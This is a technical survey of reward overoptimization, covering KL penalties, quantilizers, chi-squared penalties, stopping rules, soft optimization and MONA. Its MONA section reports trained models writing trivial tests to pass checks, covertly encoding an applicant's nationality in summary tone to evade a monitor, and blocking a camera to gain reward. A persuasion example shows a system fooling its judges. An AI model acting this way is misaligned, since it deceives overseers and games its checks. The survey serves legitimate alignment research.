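Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy, hoping to keep the model where the reward model is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely when proxy scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

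To see how, suppose the base policy's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³. Pick a large t, raise the total probability of those outputs to 10/t, and make all other outputs slightly less likely. The favoured outputs score at least t each, so they add roughly 10 points or more to the average. The KL divergence is approximately

(10/t) × log[(10/t) ÷ (1/t³)]

For t = 1,000, the new policy produces these outputs 1 per cent of the time instead of once in a billion, and the KL divergence is about 0.16 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The gain in proxy score is the same in both cases, but the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows because dividing by t outweighs the growth of the logarithm. If the scores were normally distributed, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least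 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed under the base policy, a small KL divergence from that policy allows only a small change in average true value. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The term means that the optimization has achieved nothing, not that a disaster has occurred.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, which could allow true value to rise. They worry more about training that holds the divergence fixed, as some developers do. Once the score is very high, a model trained this way can raise it more by making its rare errors even larger than by improving its ordinary answers.

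KL divergence misses the problem because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability. At t = 1,000 the favoured outputs become ten million times likelier, but the logarithm of ten million is only 16, and the policy rarely produces them. A direct cap on the increase works better. If no output may become more than 100 times likelier, scores above 1,000 can contribute at most 0.00015 points to the average, so exploiting them is hardly worthwhile. In the glitch example, the highest-scoring policy under that cap picks at random from the top 1 per cent of outputs. Only one in a hundred of these has a glitch, and the average true value is about 2.6. (Quantilizers are built on this kind of cap.)

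Best-of-n has such a cap automatically, since it can't make any output more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the cap limits how high best-of-n's proxy score can go under a broad class of heavy tails. But a cap of 100,000 is far too loose to guard against a glitch that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, as the last row of the table shows.

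Developers can also use a penalty that grows with the probability ratio itself. *Correlated Proxies* uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average ratio minus one. For the policy with t = 1,000, the divergence is about 100,000, and it rises with t instead of vanishing. *Correlated Proxies* proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward under this penalty. The bound depends on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

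Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea by training a small language model against a reward model with heavy-tailed scores. They created the heavy tails by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign, which left the ranking of answers unchanged. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, which punish large probability ratios more severely, it typically rose and levelled off.

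Best-of-n would have picked the same answers whichever power they used, because it depends only on the ranking. The collapse therefore came from the combination of the scores' scale and the KL penalty. Compressing the scores so that none can be enormous seems like an easy fix. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that some true objectives are heavy-tailed too. A stock-trading system with compressed rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

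### Measurements of real reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They examined both models' scores for 30,000 random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) and Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the Llama text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for the random sequences were harder to interpret but still consistent with a light tail.

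Kwa and colleagues also ran a search that changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score, because random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores. The best sequence it found scored about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average, and the Llama model would almost never have written it. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points. They took this as evidence of light tails, though they couldn't rule out that a stronger search would find something worse.

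Zhang and colleagues also describe widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to exploit one reward model's weaknesses, that reward model's scores developed a heavier upper tail under a KL penalty, and a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. A measurement made before optimization may therefore not describe the scores that optimization produces.

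A single measurement may also hide differences between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, and found that it ranged from light to heavy. But their scores had a fixed maximum, so a heavy tail in their sense means many answers score close to that maximum. This isn't evidence of the enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues were looking for.

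Gui and colleagues tested more directly whether the highest-scoring answers were correct, using 13 reward models, five tasks with checkable answers, and 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. In the worst case, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

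A Starling 7B reward model was among the exceptions, with a loss of 16.5 points. Light-tailed scores evidently don't guarantee safety. The favourable theorems also require the error to be independent of the true value, and in these cases it probably wasn't.

### When errors depend on true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They distinguish four things that can happen as selection on the proxy becomes ever stricter:

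- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays correlated with true value even among the top scores, and true value approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation among the top scores fades to zero, but true value still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: true value stays below its maximum.
- Strong: true value falls to its minimum.

The example with normal errors is benign, and the one with glitches is weak, since true value ends at the base policy's average.

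If true value and error are jointly normal, dependence between them usually changes little. Let a be the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Each extra point of proxy score brings (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which makes this fraction positive. If b is larger, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each extra point of proxy score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. But the proxy would then be negatively correlated with true value, which developers could notice before optimizing anything.

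In a second example, Majka and El-Mhamdi make large errors more common among outputs with low true value, and strict selection drives true value to its minimum of zero. A lighter tail makes this decline faster. If the error's density falls as 1/x³, doubling the required proxy score cuts the average true value to a quarter, and if it falls as 1/x⁵, to a sixteenth. When errors are independent of true value, heavier tails are more dangerous. Heavy tails are also harder to detect in advance.

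El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can even be unlimited. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so the problem can't be detected from the error's mean or variance. But worse outcomes have errors with heavier tails, so strict selection favours the worst outcomes and true value falls without limit.

Normal errors can also mislead if they are larger for some outputs than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for mediocre outputs, whose true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. A mediocre output then scores 10 or more about once in two million draws, while an output whose true value is that high appears less than once in 10²³. The average true value of the top scorers therefore can't rise above 1, whereas it would rise without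 limit if every output had errors with variance 4. Under strong selection, a proxy that is perfect for the best outputs but unreliable for mediocre ones can thus give worse results than one that is equally unreliable for all.

Gui and colleagues simulated proxy errors that were largest for the worst outputs, and best-of-n ended up doing worse than choosing at random. In one of the failing cases, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

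### Errors that a system creates

Random-noise models assume that error exists before selection starts. A system that can persuade its judges creates error through its own efforts, so these models may understate the danger.

Suppose a system divides its effort between quality and persuasion. Spending q units on quality adds √q to true value, and spending p units on persuasion adds k√p to the judge's error, where k is the system's skill at persuasion. The proxy score is the sum of true value and error, and the system maximizes it by spending a share 1/(1 + k²) of its effort on quality. With 100 units of effort and k = 1, the true value is 7.1 and the score is 14.1. A more capable system with 200 units and k = 3 spends a tenth of its effort on quality, which raises the score to 44.7 but lowers the true value to 4.5.

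This happens without random noise or heavy tails, and you couldn't predict it by measuring the judge's errors on the weaker system's answers. But if the stronger system were no better at persuasion (k = 1), its true value would rise to 10. The outcome depends on whether skill at persuasion grows faster than skill at the task. Experiments with human judges can partly test this.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a related problem, in which a recommendation algorithm changes its user's tastes. The user's preferences drift towards whatever they have already watched, and the designers' measure underestimates how fast. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the true objective had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the true objective. The best available setting for the true objective scored 56,539 on it. They caution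 that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real platforms.

Dependence may also explain why gold scores fell in OpenAI's experiments. If the reward models' errors had been light-tailed and independent, the scores should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large errors also tended to have features that people dislike, though they acknowledge that the errors of OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those of the open models they tested.

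### Consequences for the two views

These results make the choice of limit more important for the first view. A policy can exploit a heavy-tailed proxy while staying within a thousandth of a nat of the base policy, so a strict KL limit may offer no protection. A cap on probability ratios protects if developers set it with some idea of how common the worst errors are.

The reward models that Gui and colleagues tested give the second view some support. They asked which measurements could predict, on held-out data, where limiting n would help, and rated each one on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, almost the same as the 0.98 for a direct check of the top-scoring answers. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without knowing the right answers, scored only 0.36. At 32 answers per prompt, a reward model that ranked answers more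 accurately was also safer to optimize.

This evidence doesn't extend to much stronger selection. Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of outputs, so a defect in one output in 10,000 has almost no effect at n = 32. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the errors had a tail only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's. True value was still rising at n = 512, although by their theorem it must eventually return to the average.

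## Ways to limit optimization and how proxy quality sets the limit

Developers can't find the turning point by watching the proxy score, so they need another way to decide how far to optimize. The Goldilocks theorem doesn't give them a numerical limit, and researchers have looked for rules for calculating one. Most of these rules start from an estimate of how good the proxy is.

### Quantilizers

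Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it is a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. It needs a proxy and a base policy, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The algorithm has three steps:

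1. Rank the actions by proxy score.
2. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under the base policy.

With q = 1 this simply imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches full maximization.

The guarantee follows from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let P(a) be the base policy's probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) the harm the action does. Nobody needs to know c, but it can't be negative. Then

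expected harm = sum of Q(a)·c(a) ≤ sum of [P(a)/q]·c(a) = (1/q) × the base policy's expected harm

If the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the harm comes from the top 1 per cent of actions by proxy score. If harm were unrelated to that score, it would stay at 0.001.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. If a method makes one action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, and all the base policy's harm comes from that action, the expected harm exceeds the bound. Any method with this guarantee must therefore keep every action within the cap, and it gets the highest expected score by raising the top-scoring actions to the cap.

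In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor connected q to proxy quality. Let k be the average size of the proxy's error under the base policy. In the worst case, the proxy overestimates exactly the actions that the quantilizer favours, so

true value ≥ average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q

A smaller q raises both the first term and the possible loss. The table gives the best compromise when the base policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

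| Average error (k) | Best q | Average proxy score | Largest possible loss (k/q) | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00039 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

Each time the average error falls tenfold, the best q becomes seven or eight times smaller. A better proxy therefore justifies much more selection.

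This rule works well when errors are rare but enormous. The earlier reward model with glitches had an average error of about 0.009, which gives a q of 0.023 and a guaranteed value of 2.0. But the rule is too cautious when a proxy's noise is harmless. The equally correlated proxy with normal errors had an average error of 0.8, so large that no q guarantees a positive value. Taylor's rule would therefore have the agent do nothing, even though choosing the best of 1,000 outputs with that proxy gains 2.3 points.

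### Ordinary actions that add up to an unusual plan

The bound applies to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of many choices separately can end up with a plan that the base policy would almost never produce. If each action can become up to 10 times as likely, a plan of 10 actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely.

Taylor gives the example of a stock-trading system that buys or sells one share every minute. The base policy does each with probability one half, so no single trade can become more than twice as likely. Suppose another computer records every trade as a 0 or a 1, and after a million trades runs the record as a program. The trading system could then write the code of a dangerous AI through trades that each look ordinary.

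If the total harm is the sum of the harms of separate actions, the original bound still holds. Otherwise, the agent has to quantilize over whole plans, which is harder to compute and allows much less optimization at each step. For example, to keep a plan of 10 independent actions within 100 times its original probability, the agent could choose each action only from the top 63 per cent.

The bound also gives little assurance when ordinary actions have large hidden effects, some good and some bad. Suppose half of a person's actions prevent a harm of 100 units and the other half cause a harm of the same size. The person does no harm on balance, but a quantilizer could happen to favour the harmful half. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known maximum, an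 agent may do just as well by taking the action with the highest proxy score. Quantilization is the best choice when the effects missing from the proxy can only be harmful and have no known limit. Carey left open whether any important real task fits that description.

### Penalties for leaving the base policy

Developers can penalize moving away from the base policy instead of capping each action. In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan base this penalty on the chi-squared divergence (χ²). They measure proxy quality by r, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy.

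To derive their guarantee, rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = r × true reward + W

W is the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward, and its variance is 1 − r². When the policy changes, the gain in proxy reward is r times the gain in true reward, plus the change in W. The danger is that most of the gain in proxy reward comes from W.

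The divergence limits how much W can change. If the new policy makes an output p times as likely, the change in W is the base policy's average of (p − 1) × W. The square root of the average of (p − 1)² is √χ², and the same calculation for W gives √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product can't exceed the product of these two numbers. Therefore

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

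The factor in front of √χ² falls from 0.87 when r = 0.5 to 0.44 when r = 0.9, so developers need about half the penalty with the better proxy.

A quantilizer that picks from the top half of outputs has a χ² of 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed, it raises the average score by 0.80. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed true gain is (0.80 − 0.44)/0.9, or 0.40. With r = 0.5, the penalty of 0.87 exceeds the proxy gain, so the formula does not rule out a loss. For normally distributed scores, the formula guarantees a gain from quantilizing only if r is above about 0.60. The guaranteed gain is largest when the quantilizer picks from the top 20 per cent of outputs at r = 0.9, and from the top 3 per cent at r = 0.99.

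A worse proxy lowers the limit on the guaranteed gain, even though the formula divides by r. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that this gain can never exceed 0.27 × √χ² at r = 0.5, compared with 0.63 × √χ² at r = 0.9. In some environments it never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists, so the penalty prevents a loss without guaranteeing any improvement.

Developers usually measure the divergence between two policies by comparing the probabilities of their actions in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* proves that, for agents that act over many steps, almost no penalty based on this comparison can guarantee an improvement, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. The paper instead compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer to a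 prompt.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose insulin doses, and the proxy mainly rewarded low insulin costs. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the action probabilities but eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. On the true reward, which reflected patients' health, the base policy scored −72.6 and a policy trained on the proxy without a penalty scored −599. The best penalty on action probabilities raised the score only to −73.4, slightly below the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions raised it to −47.6, achieving 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward.

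Results were weaker in other environments. In a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignored the political cost of some decisions, the best penalty achieved only 21 per cent of the available improvement. For a chatbot, the chi-squared penalty scored slightly higher than the usual KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81, with the base policy at 16.37), but the difference was smaller than the variation between KL runs. All these figures are for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward. Developers who can't measure the true reward would have to set the strength using an estimate of r, and might choose a worse one.

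### Stopping before the proxy's slope gets too shallow

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) limit how long optimization continues. Their method uses the earlier picture of reward functions as slopes on a map of policies. They measure proxy quality by θ, the angle between the uphill directions of the proxy and the true reward.

If θ is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction that increases the proxy fastest also increases the true reward. But the environment limits what any policy can achieve. When optimization reaches one of these limits, it has to move along it, so the proxy rises more slowly. This new direction may also reduce the true reward, and overoptimization starts when it does.

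Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy's uphill direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its original rate. The true reward's uphill direction is at most φ + θ away from the path, so the true reward must still be rising if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. This is the same as requiring cos φ to be greater than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the proxy's full slope

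Optimization stops once the rate of gain falls below 87 per cent of the full slope when θ is 60 degrees, 50 per cent when θ is 30 degrees, and 17 per cent when θ is 10 degrees. A better proxy, with a smaller θ, therefore lets optimization continue around more corners. If the rate of gain never increases, the policy where optimization stops has the best worst-case true reward of any policy along the path.

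An angle of 60 degrees has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, and in the formula for the chi-squared penalty, a correlation of 0.5 likewise gives a penalty factor of 0.87. In both cases, the 0.87 measures how much of the proxy is unrelated to the true reward. But a correlation describes only what the base policy does, while the angle depends on the whole range of possible policies, so developers can't substitute one for the other.

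Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because the rule has to stop as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

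Underestimating the angle θ can do more harm than overestimating it. Developers who overestimate it stop too soon and lose some reward, but if they underestimate it, in the worst case the system overoptimizes as badly as it would have without a stopping rule.

### Soft optimization

Jeremy Gillen's "soft optimization", from 2023, sets a quantilizer's limit from measured error. Instead of a single proxy score, the system uses a probability distribution over each plan's true value. Developers test the distribution on examples they didn't use in training, which gives an upper bound, B, on how badly it predicts true values for plans from the base policy.

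Gillen treats this prediction error as the harm in Taylor's bound. Under a policy with limit q, the average error is at most about B/q (the exact formula adds a constant to keep the errors from being negative). Many value functions are consistent with that much error. The system chooses the distribution over plans with the highest worst-case average value across these functions.

The result is often a quantilizer, but not always. If the estimates for the highest-scoring plans are especially uncertain, the system also avoids some of those plans, which an ordinary quantilizer would keep. As B falls, the system optimizes harder. Taylor had earlier proved a similar result for a simpler measure of error, as Gillen acknowledged.

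The gain from this depends on how tight the error bound is. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16 per cent for an image classifier whose estimated true error was 1.8 per cent. With a ninefold overestimate, q would have to be about nine times larger to keep the same maximum loss, which would lose much of the proxy's potential benefit. Held-out examples can give a much tighter bound, but only for cases like those in the test.

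One commenter objected that almost any way of restraining an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the question is which problem people want to solve. Gillen agreed, and argued that the advantage of this approach is that its limit has an intuitive meaning and developers don't have to guess it.

Another reader thought that soft optimization limits the damage from a flawed proxy but doesn't remove it, and that people would always be tempted to optimize a little more. Gillen accepted both points. Policies with overestimated values would still have a slight advantage, but Gillen expected the resulting error to stay constant as better proxies permitted more optimization. A calculated limit might be slightly harder to relax than one picked by hand, but this is a fairly weak safeguard, since a company under pressure could still change the assumptions in the calculation.

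Ordinary actions can add up to an unusual plan, so Gillen wanted the system to choose each action in light of the earlier ones and keep the whole plan within the limit. A commenter objected that real problems rarely divide exactly into such steps. If the division is only approximate, the plan may still become much more unusual than the limit allows.

### Limiting how far ahead a system plans

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) restricts a system's planning rather than its distance from a base policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with all the rewards that follow. A system can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking step because it makes cheating possible later, even if nobody understands the connection.

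MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be. The system can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. The overseer doesn't need to recognize cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same feedback.

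In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it had never seen. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

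In the second, the model summarized a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but raised doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

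The monitor seems to have contributed little to this secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the original model already tended to avoid the subject.

The third environment was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera with one box so that it can get reward for both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized and how accurate the approval was. Longer planning made cheating more likely, but with inaccurate approval the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task at all. Better approval let the agent succeed with less planning of its own, so a strict limit on planning reduced performance less. Even with very noisy approval,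 at least one planning horizon gave good results without cheating.

The guarantee depends on the overseer basing approval on predicted results, because an overseer who waits to see the actual results can reward a trick without noticing it. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

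MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The coding model could still write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. A model can also gain by persuading the overseer that its current step is good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Here too, the limit depends on the quality of the judgement.

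The main drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. They thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025 and did not recommend the method for them.

### Thresholds and pessimism in language models

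Newer methods apply similar ideas while a language model writes its answer, without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to stay above a threshold. The idea is that once an answer is harmless enough, people gain little from a higher harmlessness score. Developers can choose the threshold by having a stronger model judge which answers are better, and refine it with human feedback.

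*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) measured where such a threshold should go. The share of safe answers rose steeply as the safety score approached zero, then levelled off at about 90 per cent, so maximizing the score beyond zero would have added optimization pressure for almost no benefit. But a threshold can't remove the unsafe answers that remain, about 10 per cent of the total, because that would take a reward model that can distinguish them from the safe ones. The system also still maximizes the main score, so it can still overoptimize it.

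Pessimistic methods change the proxy itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the problem that a reward model may be accurate only for typical answers, while best-of-n selects exceptional ones. The method lowers the scores of answers for which the reward model's estimate is uncertain. For example, if developers subtracted the full uncertainty, an answer with a score of 9 and an uncertainty of 4 would lose to one with a score of 7 and an uncertainty of 1. This allows strong selection among familiar answers and much less among unfamiliar ones. The method works only if the overrated answers also have high measured uncertainty, and a persuasive falsehood written in a familiar style might have low uncertainty.

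### Where the estimate of proxy quality comes from

The main methods limit different things, but each needs some measure of proxy quality to set the limit.

| Method | What it limits | What developers need to estimate | What a better proxy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | How much likelier any action can become | Average harm or error under the base policy | A smaller q |
| Chi-squared penalty | Divergence from the base policy | Correlation under the base policy | A weaker penalty |
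| Early stopping | How long optimization continues | Angle between proxy and true reward | A later stop |
| Soft optimization | How much likelier any plan can become | Prediction error on held-out examples | A smaller q |
| MONA | Planning across steps | How large a step the overseer can judge | Larger steps |

This supports the second view's claim that better proxies make more optimization safe. It also means that advocates of limits still have to measure proxy quality, because a developer who knows nothing about it has no principled way to choose q, set the strength of a penalty or decide when to stop optimizing.

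The obvious way to measure the quality of a learned reward model is to sample outputs from the base policy and compare the proxy's scores with careful judgements. *Correlated Proxies* proves that if the proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is at least 1 − ε. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the angle between the two rewards from expert evaluations. The guarantees for quantilizers and chi-squared penalties use only measurements under the base policy, because the limit restricts how far the system can move from that policy.

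When errors are rare, these measurements require many outputs. If people check n independent outputs and find no harmful ones, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm is below about 3/n. To establish the base harm of 0.001 in the first quantilizer example, they would have to check about 3,000 outputs and find none harmful. To use a q of 0.0001 with the same maximum harm of 0.1, they would need about 300,000.

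A smaller test can be badly misleading. In the example with glitches in one output out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 outputs would have a 90 per cent chance of containing none. If it contained none, the measured correlation would be 1 instead of 0.71, and according to the formula the system would need no penalty.

The human ratings may also be wrong. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with the true objective. The proxy's correlation with the true objective could then be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.99. At 0.72, developers would need a chi-squared penalty more than twice as strong as the one they would calculate from the ratings. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because the error is in the ratings.

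The guarantees cover changes the system makes to its own behaviour, but not changes in its circumstances. If developers test a reward model on everyday questions and people then use the system for medical advice, the measured correlation may no longer apply, even if the system never departs from its base policy. The same problem arises if developers use each optimized model as the base policy for the next round. Five rounds with q = 0.1 could make some behaviour 100,000 times as likely as at the start. Developers would have to measure the harm again after every round to know whether the next one was safe.

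Karwowski and colleagues suggest a way to combine limits with better proxies. When the stopping rule applies, developers could collect more information about the true reward, then resume optimization if that information reduces the possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. This works as long as people can still judge the system's behaviour accurately at the point where it stopped.

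## Experiments that vary the proxy, the pressure and the model's capability

In an experiment with a gold reward model, the gold score is the true objective by definition, whereas human ratings may be wrong. Researchers can therefore check every output against the true objective, and change the proxy, the optimization pressure or the policy while holding the rest constant.

### Larger reward models and more data

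Gao and colleagues introduced this design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to score pairs of answers written by a GPT-3 language model, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labeled pairs, then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

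Best-of-n produced the curve αd − βd² described earlier, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning produced a different one:

gold score = αd − βd·log d

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then used it to predict the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and a later experiment confirmed the prediction.

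In both formulas, α determines how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Under reinforcement learning, the turning point lies where log d = α/β − 1. α hardly changed, so proxy size affected the turning point mainly through β. The turning point is very sensitive to β. If α were 1, for example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 would move the turning point from a KL divergence of about 400 nats to about 3,000 and roughly double the peak gold score. Under best-of-n, halving β at the same α would double the peak and move the turning point to four times the KL divergence.

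Beyond about 2,000 comparisons, training the proxy on more data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies are about equally robust if they predict held-out comparisons equally well, even when they differ in size and training data. If this holds generally, developers can estimate a proxy's robustness before they optimize anything, as the second view requires.

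Changing the policy's size had less effect. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, because it started from a higher gold score. But both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. In this experiment the more capable model did not exploit the proxy sooner, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

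A better proxy changed the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but a KL penalty didn't improve it. The penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, which had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### A law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias derive one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain a system can achieve grows as √min(log M, K).

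In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers suitable. The system has access to the M comparisons and chooses a suitable answer. Its average gain over the base policy then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K in this formula is the limit set by optimization pressure. The base policy chooses without any information about rewards. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy within K nats of the base policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of every reward. With 8 nats, the maximum gain is 4σ.

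The other term is the limit set by the data. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The system can therefore at most pick the best of about 2pM answers. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

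Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this ceiling. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. They then choose the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt, as far as the KL budget allows. Because the ranking covers √(2M) answers instead of 2M, the logarithm is about half as large, and the gain is smaller by a factor of about √2.

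The table gives the law without the constants. The useful budget is where K equals log M. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one brings no further gain.

| Comparisons (M) | Useful budget (nats) | Ceiling on the gain (600 comparisons = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| 30,000 | 10.3 | 1.27 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 1.40 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 1.80 |

The right budget therefore grows slowly with the data, by 0.69 nats for each doubling. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, doubles the budget and raises the ceiling by about 40 per cent. Doubling the ceiling would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

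The increase is larger if comparisons carry over poorly from one prompt to another. If only 1 answer in 100 suits a given prompt, the upper bound rises by 84 per cent, from 2.3σ at 600 comparisons to 4.2σ at 300,000. But both figures are lower than if every answer suited every prompt (3.8σ and 5.2σ).

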